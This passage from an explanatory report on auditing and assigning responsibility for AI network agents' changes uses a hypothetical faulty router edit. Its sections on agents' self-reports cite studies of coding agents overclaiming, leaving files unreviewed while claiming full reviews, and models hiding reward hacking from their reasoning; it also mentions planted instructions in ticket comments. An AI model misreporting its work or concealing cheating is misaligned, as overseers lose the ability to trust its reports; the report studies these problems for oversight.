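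Entry 3 is the easiest to change because nothing follows it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, and the chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry. They propose closing the log in batches of 100. The recorder combines the hashes in a batch pair by pair until one value is left, called the root of a Merkle tree. It then links each root to the one before. This caught the tampering at the last entry too. It also lets an auditor check a single entry without seeing the rest of the batch. The check needs only about seven other hashes, because each hash doubles the number of entries covered and seven doublings are enough for 100.

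A dishonest company could still keep two internally consistent logs and show one to its partner and the other to an investigator. Neither the chain nor the tree revealed this in any of the ten tests. Detecting it requires a copy of the roots where both parties can check it. Bindschaedler and colleagues put theirs on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 for 100,000 entries. They don't recommend this for everyone. A hash chain in storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit, and two companies that trust the same timestamping service can use that. Alice's employer might want a public record if it and the partner firm had no timestamping service they both trusted and disagreed about who had opened the server.

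| Measure | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Storage that the agent can only add to | The agent didn't edit an entry after the harness sent it | That the harness sent every entry |
| Hash chain with an outside copy of the latest hash | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries up to that hash | That the entries were true when written |
| Signature on an entry | The entry came from someone with a particular key and hasn't changed since | That the signer was truthful, or that nobody had stolen the key |
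| Custody by a separate team | The agent's team couldn't rewrite the log by itself | That the custodians are honest |

All four measures protect entries already written. An attacker who takes over the machine that runs the harness can write false entries from then on, with valid hashes and signatures. The recorder also can't log actions that bypass it. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of audit by software. They suggest special hardware that can prove which program is running, but they haven't built this part. A simpler partial defence is to compare edge-1's own accounting with the broker's log every day and investigate any session that appears in only one of them.

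A signature can also prove what Ben approved if he signs a hash of the exact edit, although he may still not have understood it. If he signs only the ticket, he can truthfully deny that he approved replacing the list. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend replacing the approver's name in a text field with a signature that ties the approver to the specific action. Booth and colleagues' list of open questions for NIST still includes how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorization so that nobody can credibly deny either.

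Few systems seem to protect their logs with signatures or tamper evidence yet. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording what agents do. The descriptions of the monitoring and record-keeping systems among them mention neither protection. Wang and colleagues consider an ordinary log adequate for debugging, where the same people write and read it, but inadequate for an audit by anyone else.

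### Whether the network did what was asked

Even an intact record of commands doesn't show that the change worked. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes EvidenceNet, an experimental system tested on small emulated networks. EvidenceNet decides whether a group of network agents has finished its job, and the agents can't declare their own success.

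Before the job starts, the operator writes a completion contract, which lists the required observations. Each entry gives the router to query, the exact command, the result that counts as success and how recent that result must be. After the change, a broker collects the results itself. Each evidence record lists who requested the observation, who collected it, the router, the command, the full output and its hash, the time, and an "epoch", a counter that goes up by one after every successful configuration command. Any observation from an earlier epoch is out of date.

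For CHG-4127, the contract could require that the partner can reach the server, that 203.0.113.77 can't, and that the management network can open an SSH session to each router. Under the epoch rule, the checks on edge-1 expire when the agent later changes edge-2. The broker then has to repeat them, which would reveal any damage the edge-2 change did to edge-1.

The main experiment used 45 recorded sequences of router commands from agents' runs, 15 from a task with OSPF and 30 from two tasks with BGP, the protocol through which separately run networks exchange routes. Zhang, Huang and Qiu replayed each sequence on fresh copies of the network. A separate evaluator, which the agents couldn't see, found that 32 sequences produced the right result and 13 didn't. A method that judged completion from the commands and their immediate results was right about the 13 failures but couldn't confirm any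 of the 32 successes. EvidenceNet, which used fresh observations, agreed with the evaluator on all 45.

The comparison is deliberately uneven because the first method received no observations of the network after the change. It shows that a company needs these observations, but not that EvidenceNet is better than other ways to collect them.

Fresh observations are useful only if they come from the right place and time. In a second experiment, Zhang, Huang and Qiu ran several checks on dossiers, each containing the evidence records for one decision. Nine dossiers were sound, and each of the others had a known problem.

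| Evidence in the dossier | Did the network work? | Accepted on content alone | Accepted with rules on source and freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Yes | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Substituted from another record | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected before a fault | No | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected after the fault | No | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The check on content alone accepted all 27 dossiers with misattributed, substituted or stale evidence. In 18 of these the network happened to be working, so the conclusion was right even though the evidence didn't support it. The other nine are more serious, because the check passed the work as finished although the network was broken. On edge-1, this would be like accepting an SSH test from 08:50 as proof that the change at 09:00 had done no harm.

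EvidenceNet also uses a language model to assess each dossier, but this part worked badly. Zhang, Huang and Qiu took six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each. One version contained an outdated snapshot, another attributed output to a command that the contract didn't include, a third contained a later observation that contradicted an earlier one, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as a router's own output. Two verifiers, based on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every dossier three times, and both accepted all 24 altered ones every time. A short program with fixed rules rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound ones.

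The program had an advantage because its rules covered exactly these four defects. It would miss a fifth kind. The two models are also smaller or older than the best models of December 2026, which might do better. Still, a company that can describe a defect precisely has little reason to use a model to detect it.

EvidenceNet assumes that its broker is honest and that routers report their state truthfully. A signature on a false report would only prove which router sent it. The system can't detect a configuration change that bypasses it, or harm that the contract's author forgot to cover. If nobody had listed SSH from the management network in the contract, the failed change to edge-1 would have passed.

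### Agents' reports of their own work

At the end of CHG-4127, netops-agent will write a summary such as "Added the partner's range on edge-1 and edge-2 and verified connectivity". Alice is most likely to read this record, but several studies from 2026 show that she shouldn't rely on it. All of them concern coding or file-review agents, so the rates may differ for network agents.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 agent reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 percent). In one session outside this sample, an agent said its fix ensured that a database's tables existed before other programs looked for them. The agent had changed the code, but the new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed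 to run. The user found out only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents had opened the files they were asked to review. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Claude Fable 5, among the stronger models tested, left 53 of 100 reviews incomplete and gave a misleading report on 40 of those 53. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

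Smyth and colleagues deliberately draw no conclusion about the agent's intent. Intent hardly matters for an audit, because a false claim of "verified connectivity" misinforms Alice just as much whether the agent was deceptive or careless.

Even an accurate summary omits most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 programming sessions and found that the final report referred to about one action in eleven. Summaries are meant to leave some things out, but it is more worrying that reports increasingly resembled the agent's original plan as its actions departed from it. If netops-agent planned to test SSH after each commit and skipped the test on edge-2, its summary might well describe a test after every commit.

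Another model can check the report against the log, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's verdicts on 99 claims with their own. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims they judged unsupported, so they discarded that measure. Yang, He and colleagues had more success with a detector that uses a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and checks for kinds of false claim they had already catalogued. It scored 93 percent on a measure that balances missed false claims against false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model given a one-line request. Both methods need the log, so a company that stores only the report can't use either.

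False reports also spread when agents rely on each other's messages. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten claims of completed repairs in a working multi-agent system that used such claims as its audit trail. Of the claims about code, 40 percent failed. Ten claims are too few to establish a general rate, but the failures are a good reason to label agents' statements as such in the joined record and keep them separate from test results.

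### Whether stated reasons explain an action

An investigator will also want to know why the model wrote "replace". Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the harness can store it. Alice can also ask the agent afterwards. Either explanation may differ from the actual cause.

Researchers test this by asking a model the same question with and without a misleading hint, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they can check whether the model mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1 to 20 percent of cases.

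*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models, and found that the models mentioned the hint more often in their reasoning than in their answers. In 55.4 percent of cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8 percent it mentioned the hint in neither. An investigator with only the answers would therefore have found the influence in about a third of the cases, compared with about 88 percent for one who also had the reasoning.

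These figures make reasoning text worth keeping, but companies often can't get it. Only 11.5 percent of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined contained any. That text was typically 40 characters long, which suggests that the products had stored summaries. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their record. They argue that it varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy problems, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Their "intent" field contains the proposed tool call instead. This is a sensible reading of NIST's request for logs of agents' "actions and intent", because the proposed call is a fact that the harness can record.

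People disagree about how much the reasoning is worth as evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a high standard, requiring that the steps actually affect the conclusion and include every important cause. A stated reason that fails either test can persuade a reader without explaining anything. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a forum post on Anthropic's 2025 research, reports that models trained in settings where they could cheat for a high score learned to do so, but in most of those settings they almost never mentioned it in their reasoning.

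METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) replies that most safety work doesn't need the chain of thought to be completely accurate. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that require planning or memory. On this view, the text only needs to contain enough information for people to monitor the model, and METR's experiments suggest that it might. Both sides could be right about CHG-4127. If the model needed several steps to work out the edit, the scratchpad may show where it went wrong, but if it wrote "replace" out of habit, there may be nothing to find.

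Wang and colleagues offer a practical way to record the difference. They separate links that the software recorded as they happened, links that someone inferred later, and links that the agent only declared. "The broker sent this edit" is recorded. "The ticket comment caused the edit" is inferred, even if the log shows that the model had read the comment. "I replaced the list because the old format was obsolete" is declared, which is the weakest of the three.

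A better way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the job again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this automatically. In one example, the model Gemma misread a line of random-number code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. This is much stronger evidence that the names misled Gemma than any explanation from the model would be. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2 in model fees.

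Alice's employer could do the same in a lab. It would give the same model version the same ticket and access list 30 times, then another 30 times with the suspicious comment removed, and count how often the edit contained "replace". If the count fell from 25 to 1, the comment would be the likely cause. If the mistake appeared only once or twice in each set, it was probably a rare error with no single trigger. Either result would describe the model's general behaviour, not the one run on 1 December. The employer would also need full copies of everything the model had read, because hashes can't be turned back into text, and the provider would have to still offer the old version.

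### What full recording costs

There is therefore a strong case for keeping everything, and storage is the smallest objection for a network team. Shah and Kathrotia measured an average of 524 bytes per record. At that size, a team whose agents handled 500 requests a week, with 100 records each, would produce about 26 megabytes a week, or 1.4 gigabytes a year. The full texts need more space, but the harness can store each one once and refer to it by its hash. Storage matters more to a large provider. A million runs a day, with a thousand records of roughly the same size per run, would produce half a terabyte a day before counting any full texts. Writing the records adds negligible delay, since the typical record took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write.

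Secrets are a bigger problem because a router's configuration can contain passwords and keys, and a harness that stores everything the model reads will collect them from every device. An attacker who couldn't get into edge-1 might find it easier to get into the log. Wang and colleagues warn that such records can themselves become a security risk.

Hashing a sensitive value doesn't necessarily hide it. There are only about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, so a computer can quickly hash them all and see which one matches the logged hash. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, because nobody can make that comparison without the secret key. They would keep full text in a separate store with encryption or strict access control.

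The joined record also contains detailed information about people, including Alice's messages to the agent, her working hours and how long Ben spent on each approval. The company has good reason to check approval times, since an approval after two seconds suggests that nobody read the edit. But if managers use the log to rank staff, engineers may move their discussions from the ticket to private messages, leaving the next investigator with less evidence.

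Selective disclosure can limit which log entries each person sees. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the recorder encrypts each entry with a separate key. An investigator who needs three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and can still check that those entries belong to the original log. The protection depends on cooperation, because the company derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key, and anyone who obtains that key can read the whole batch.

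Encryption also lets the company delete text from a log that nobody is supposed to alter. When the company destroys an entry's key, the text becomes unreadable, but its hash stays in the chain and the other entries still pass their checks. The company also has to destroy or replace the batch key, because it could use that to derive the entry's key again. Before it does so, it needs to arrange another way to read any entries in the batch that it wants to keep.

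How long the company needs to keep the full texts depends on how long a mistake might go unnoticed. Losing management access to edge-1 is obvious within minutes, but a misplaced rule that lets the infected machine reach the server might go unnoticed for months. The company could keep the short records for years and delete the full texts sooner, but it then could no longer rerun the job to test a possible cause. If the agent keeps memories between jobs, the company needs to keep records longer. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the source of each memory for as long as the agent can use it, because an instruction planted in March could affect a change in October.

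Wang and colleagues point out that collecting less conflicts with proving more, since an auditor may need the material that a company removes. If the harness deletes every ticket comment to protect privacy, the record can't show whether one of them contained a planted instruction. For CHG-4127, the harness could follow a fixed rule that removes only the values in known password and key fields and leaves a marker where each value was. It would do this before computing the hash. The comments would stay in the encrypted store, and the investigator would need a key to read them.

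## Who answers for a change the agent made

The joined record for CHG-4127 shows that the model wrote "replace" and that the broker accepted it. It doesn't establish who is responsible, partly because someone can be responsible in four ways: they may have to explain what happened, repair the damage and its cause, face discipline, or pay for the losses. All four fall on an engineer who works alone and types a bad command, but when an agent makes the mistake, they are usually split among different people and companies.

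Suppose Alice's employer wrote the broker itself and bought netops-agent from a vendor that uses another developer's model. Carla leads the team that runs the agent and the broker, so she is the agent's owner. The faulty list was live for ten minutes, during which customers who connect through edge-1 had no service.

| Party | Explains | Repairs | May face discipline | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
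| Alice, who asked for the change | What she requested and what she knew | Nothing on the router, but she tells the partner about the delay | If she misdescribed the job or ignored a warning | Very unlikely |
| Ben, who approved it | What he saw before he approved | Nothing | If he approved the ticket without reading it | Very unlikely |
| Carla, who owns the agent | Why the broker accepted a "replace" | The broker | If she knew about the gap and left it open | Very unlikely |
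| The employer | The outage, to customers and any regulator | Service on edge-1 | A regulator may penalise it | Customers, as its contracts with them require |
| The agent's vendor | How its editing tool works | The tool, if it lets a model replace a whole list by default | The employer may cancel the contract | Little, if the contract limits its liability |
| The model's developer | Known weaknesses of that model version | Later versions of the model | Its customers may switch to another model | Probably nothing, unless a court finds the model defective |

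The timestamps in the record count in Alice and Ben's favor. Ben approved the ticket eleven minutes before the model wrote the edit, so he can't have overlooked the word "replace" in it. Alice had twelve seconds between the edit and the commit, and the system did not prompt her in that time. Both still owe an explanation, because the investigator needs to know what they intended.

Whether Carla should be disciplined depends on facts outside the log. If an engineer had told her in October that the broker ignored the operation, discipline would be reasonable. If nobody had thought of it, the company would gain more from her frank account of how the broker was designed, and she is less likely to give one if she expects to be punished.

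### The operator, the employer or the maker

Some people would hold the person who ran the agent responsible for all of this, because she chose to use it, she knew the job, and a rule that names one person is easy to apply. Alexey Grigorev accepted the blame for the DataTalks.Club deletion on roughly these grounds, but he had removed the safety checks himself, whereas Alice had no control over the broker.

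Others would hold the organization responsible because it decides what the agent can reach, profits from the faster work and can afford better safeguards. The law already holds employers responsible for harm their staff cause at work, under a doctrine called respondeat superior. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains why this doctrine fits AI agents poorly. The doctrine "applies only when the employee has committed a tort", meaning a civil wrong such as negligence, and it is hard to see how software with no legal duties could commit one. A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent. The institute warns that this comparison may hide important differences between people and AI systems, and prefers law that addresses AI systems directly.

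A customer of Alice's employer may not need the doctrine, because the customer could argue that the company was itself negligent in deploying a broker that didn't check for "replace". This claim concerns decisions by people, so the agent's legal status doesn't matter.

The third view puts responsibility on the maker. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compares AI to a toy car. Parents can sue the maker if a defective toy car injures their child, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. Also, only the maker can correct a model's behavior for all customers at once.

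Makers can reply that an agent's dangers, unlike those built into a toy car, depend heavily on where the customer deploys it. The vendor of netops-agent has never seen edge-1 and doesn't know that the management network depends on one line of its access list. This is a good reply when the customer ignored a clear warning or gave the agent far more access than the job needed. It is weaker if the vendor sold the product specifically to edit access lists, because accidentally replacing a list is then an obvious mistake to guard against.

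More than one party contributed to the deletion at PocketOS, so each view of who was responsible had some facts in its favour. The customer had left a powerful token on disk, the hosting company's API deleted volumes immediately, and the agent acted on a guess.

### Many hands and the nearest human

This difficulty predates AI agents. *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, names four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm that involves computers. The first is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that no one seems responsible for the harm. The others are the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and a software industry that claims ownership of its products but disclaims liability for them.

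One of her main examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The software was faulty, but the designers had also removed hardware safeguards that earlier models had, and the manufacturer was slow to believe reports of injuries. All four of her barriers could arise in the edge-1 case. Six parties contributed to the change, the vendor may call the "replace" a known quirk of language models, Alice may say that the agent did it, and the vendor's contract may limit what it pays.

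When many people share the blame for an accident, much of it can end up with whoever was closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator who had little control over the technology absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

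Elish draws on accidents in control rooms and cockpits. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that it had closed. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. In both cases much of the blame went to the people at the controls. Alice could be misled as the reactor operators were if netops-agent's summary listed a test as done when the agent had only planned it.

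These few detailed histories show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Reports about the Kiro disruption show why people suspect it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists a report headlined "Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake", and its automated classification gives AI as the main cause, whereas Amazon gave user error. Neither label helps much unless we know who set up the role, what the engineer could see and whether she had time to intervene.

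The usual reply to Nissenbaum and Elish is that nobody is careful when blame is spread over everyone. This has some merit. Suppose making the broker check the operation would cost $15,000 and prevent a loss of $60,000. A party that bore the whole loss would pay for the check. If six parties each bore a sixth, each would save only $10,000, so none would pay for it alone.

But concentrating the loss on Alice wouldn't help either, because she can't change the broker. She could only refuse to use the agent or watch it nervously. The check gets built if the loss falls on a party that can build it, here the employer and, within the company, Carla. Nissenbaum's concern and the reply to it therefore lead to much the same advice, which is to assign each duty, before anything goes wrong, to someone with the power to carry it out.

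People can also use Elish's idea to excuse too much. If Alice had given the agent her own SSH key so it could bypass the broker, she would deserve much of the blame even though the model wrote the edit. The useful test is what each person could have known and changed, regardless of how close they were to the accident.

### What the contracts leave with the customer

Most makers of agents start from the position that the customer is responsible for the agent's changes, as Anthropic does in its guidance for Claude Code. Such guidance describes how the maker expects people to work, but the contract matters more when somebody has to pay.

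Contracts for business software commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. They also tend to exclude lost profits, often the largest part of the loss after an outage. If Alice's employer pays $2,000 a month for netops-agent and loses $60,000, such a limit leaves it with at least $36,000 of the loss, even if the vendor admits its product was faulty. An employer that buys a model and an agent separately may face two liability limits, and each vendor may suspect the other's product.

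A contract binds only the parties to it. Customers who lost service through edge-1 never agreed to the vendor's terms, so those terms can't stop them from suing the vendor. Such a suit may still be difficult, because courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses outside a contract. Their easiest claim is usually against Alice's employer, which promised them a working service.

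A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, would void business contracts "that offload a frontier developer's liability onto others". The developer would count as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else altered it substantially and in a way the developer could not foresee. Courts would consider whether the model had adequate human controls, security measures and testing before release.

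The model bill would also let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. The injured party could then collect the whole sum from any one of them, and whichever one paid could recover the others' shares. Suppose a court found the employer 60 percent at fault for a $60,000 loss, the vendor 30 percent and the developer 10 percent. A customer could collect the full amount from the vendor, which would recover $36,000 from the employer and $6,000 from the developer, leaving it to bear $18,000. This eases the problem of many hands for the victim, who doesn't have to work out the shares before getting paid, but the vendor takes the risk that the employer or developer can't pay.

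### California's rule on autonomous AI

California has removed one of the excuses that Nissenbaum describes. Under *California AB 316* (2025), defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI covers netops-agent because it includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

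The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls it "narrow but targeted", which seems right. It creates no new claim, so a customer who sues Alice's employer still has to prove negligence, breach of contract or some other wrong. Defendants can still dispute the cause of the harm, argue that they could not have foreseen it, and present evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

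In the edge-1 case, AB 316 would bar the employer from arguing in its defense that the model replaced the list on its own. The employer could still argue that the vendor's tool was badly designed, and the vendor could answer that the employer's broker should have caught the edit. The law permits both arguments about comparative fault and doesn't determine how much the employer owes.

A company may argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. This resembles the defence that California's AB 316 bans, but the law expressly allows evidence on foreseeability, so courts will have to distinguish the two. For network agents, the argument is likely to weaken as public tests and incident reports accumulate, because a company can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable that an agent might change more than the user asked.

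### European duties and when they apply

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, so an operator of netops-agent first needs to know whether the agent is one. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity.

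Work on a telecom network or a cloud provider's routers could involve critical digital infrastructure, but that alone doesn't place an agent in the AI Act's critical infrastructure category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of the European Commission's draft guidelines, calls the category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once, including intended use as a safety component. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. They exclude systems meant only for cybersecurity.

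Netops-agent opens a path for a partner's traffic, so it probably isn't a safety component. The Act's formal definition also covers a component whose failure endangers health, safety or property, and someone could argue that netops-agent qualifies because a mistake on a telecom network can block emergency calls. But that reading would cover almost any tool that configures a phone network, and the EU has signalled that it wants a narrower one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, calls the notion of a safety component "crucial" for classification and states that it should be "targeted".

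The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) may help with borderline cases. However, they state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

If an agent is high-risk, the company that supplies it has to design it to record events automatically. People must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The company that uses the agent has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Each company has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A company that builds an agent for its own network counts as both supplier and user, so it has both sets of duties.

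These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that the regulation postponed the start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. McCann FitzGerald says the substance of the duties has otherwise not changed, so a company can plan for them now.

A less well-known European law, Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, probably matters more for network agents. The October 2024 regulation sets cybersecurity rules for cloud providers, data centres, managed service providers and several other digital businesses, and it applies whether a person, a script or an agent makes the change. It does not cover ordinary telecom operators, but they have duties under NIS2, the broader cybersecurity directive it is based on.

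Under the regulation, these companies must, where appropriate, log privileged access, the activity of administrator accounts and changes to critical configuration files. They must protect the logs from unauthorised changes and keep their systems' clocks synchronised. Administrators must have separate accounts for administrative work, with rights as individual and restricted as possible. Companies must also link each user's identity to a single person, and may allow shared identities only where they are necessary, approved and documented.

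It's unclear how this rule applies to an agent that uses Alice's login. The text refers to identities that several persons share, and netops-agent isn't a person, so a lawyer could argue that the login still belongs to Alice alone. But a company links accounts to individuals to learn who acted, which suggests that the login should count as shared. A separate account for the agent, with Carla documented as the person responsible for it, would avoid the argument.

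Directive 2024/2853, which revises the EU's rules on defective products, treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable without proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so an agent sold earlier generally falls under the old rules. If a defendant refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. A vendor that keeps no useful logs may therefore find it hard to defend itself.

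The directive, however, would help Alice's employer very little. Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data. It doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, or a company's lost revenue. The employer would have to rely on its contract with the vendor. Someone injured because the outage disabled a medical alarm at home would have a much better claim.

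### American proposals to make developers pay

The United States has no comparable federal law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that federal AI legislation is moving slowly, so in the near term people who are harmed will mainly have to sue under existing laws. It adds that the growing use of agents has made liability much more urgent. Several members of Congress want to make it easier to sue developers for such harm.

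The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In early December 2026 it was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

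In the edge-1 case, much would depend on who counts as a third party. Customers who lost service would seem to qualify, since they had no part in the decision to use the agent. Alice's employer may not, because it is the agent's user. Its network was damaged first, but the employer had the most power to prevent the damage. A rule that covered only outsiders would compensate people who had no say and still give companies a reason to check their brokers.

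Causation would also be harder to establish than the phrase "unintended actions" makes it sound. The model wrote "replace", but this could affect edge-1 only after the vendor's harness and the employer's broker had passed it on. If the developer had to pay the whole loss, it would be paying partly for a gap in a program it had never seen. But an agent always acts through other software, so the developer would almost never pay if it owed nothing whenever somebody else's software was involved.

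Another draft from October, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would clarify when AI developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. According to the National Law Review, developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. Deployers, the companies that use the systems, could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications, but could ask a court to dismiss the case if the developer is available and able to pay. That last provision would give the employer a reason to describe every failure as a product defect. Netops-agent's vendor would answer that the employer had misused the agent by connecting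 it to an inadequate broker.

Some people doubt that more liability is the right tool. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes an approach that offers companies immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosures. In principle, a company that isn't afraid of lawsuits will be more open about its failures, which would help network teams, who need to know which mistakes a model tends to make. But immunity removes the financial reason to prevent a failure that the auditors didn't think to look for, and the victims of that failure bear the losses unless someone else compensates them.

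### What a regulator asked AT&T

Telecom regulators already have a way to deal with bad changes, developed for human mistakes. On 22 February 2024, at 2:42 a.m., an AT&T Mobility employee added a new, misconfigured piece of equipment to the live network during routine maintenance. Three minutes later, the network disconnected every device to stop the fault from spreading. According to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), the outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to emergency centres. AT&T took close to two hours to undo the change and at least twelve to restore service fully.

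The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecom companies, found that two employees had contributed to the outage. One had made the configuration error and the other had loaded the change onto the network. The FCC's report names neither. It lists several factors behind the extent and length of the outage, "all attributable to AT&T Mobility", and treats the second employee's ability to load an unapproved change as evidence that the company lacked proper controls.

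This strongly supports the view that the organization should answer, at least to the public. It doesn't settle how AT&T should have treated the two employees, because the FCC's job is to regulate the company. Still, the investigators asked why one person's mistake could disconnect a whole country, and the reasons they found were mostly decisions that neither employee had made.

The FCC's findings can serve as questions for the employer in the failure case.

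| What the FCC examined at AT&T | What Alice's employer could answer about edge-1 |
|---|---|
| Did a colleague review the configuration? AT&T's procedures required this, but nobody did it | Ben approved the ticket before the edit existed, and nobody reviewed the edit |
| Could someone load a change that nobody had approved? Yes | Yes, because the broker compared only the rule |
| Did laboratory tests reveal the danger? No | The joined record contains no laboratory test |
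| Did tests after the change catch the fault quickly? No adequate test did | Yes. The SSH test failed 20 seconds after the commit |
| Did other equipment contain the error? No | Largely. The agent had not started on edge-2 |
| Could the network recover promptly? No, because devices overwhelmed the registration systems | Yes. Edge-1 restored the old list after ten minutes |

The employer does well on recovery but badly on review, and pointing out that an agent wrote the edit would not improve its answers. AT&T's corrections would suit the employer too. AT&T added technical controls to its network within 48 hours, and later changed its procedures so that maintenance can't begin until someone confirms that the required reviews have taken place.

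American wireless providers must also notify the FCC within 120 minutes of discovering a reportable outage, file an initial report within 72 hours and file a final one within 30 days. An outage is generally reportable if it lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects either an emergency call centre or at least 900,000 user minutes (for example, 30,000 users for half an hour). Even if Alice's employer were a wireless provider, the ten-minute outage on edge-1 would be too short to be reportable, but it might have become reportable if the commit had had no timer.

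Two hours is little time to collect logs from a harness, a broker and an unreachable router, so a provider that uses agents would need to have those logs combined into one record before an incident, and have someone available at night who can read it. Investigators also ask for more than logs. The FCC's staff reviewed AT&T's written answers and interviewed its personnel, then referred the case to the FCC's enforcement bureau for possible violations of FCC rules.

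In November 2024, the FCC published *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers*, which reminded the industry of practices, most of which had existed for a decade or more. Under these practices, companies should have a documented plan for backing out of a change, check complex changes before committing them, and test again afterwards. Contractors and suppliers' staff who work in critical network facilities should follow the company's current written procedure, which should specify how much oversight they need. This last practice was written for people, but it is a sensible model for a vendor's agent because it leaves the network operator in charge of the procedure, whoever does the work.

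### Naming the people before the agent starts

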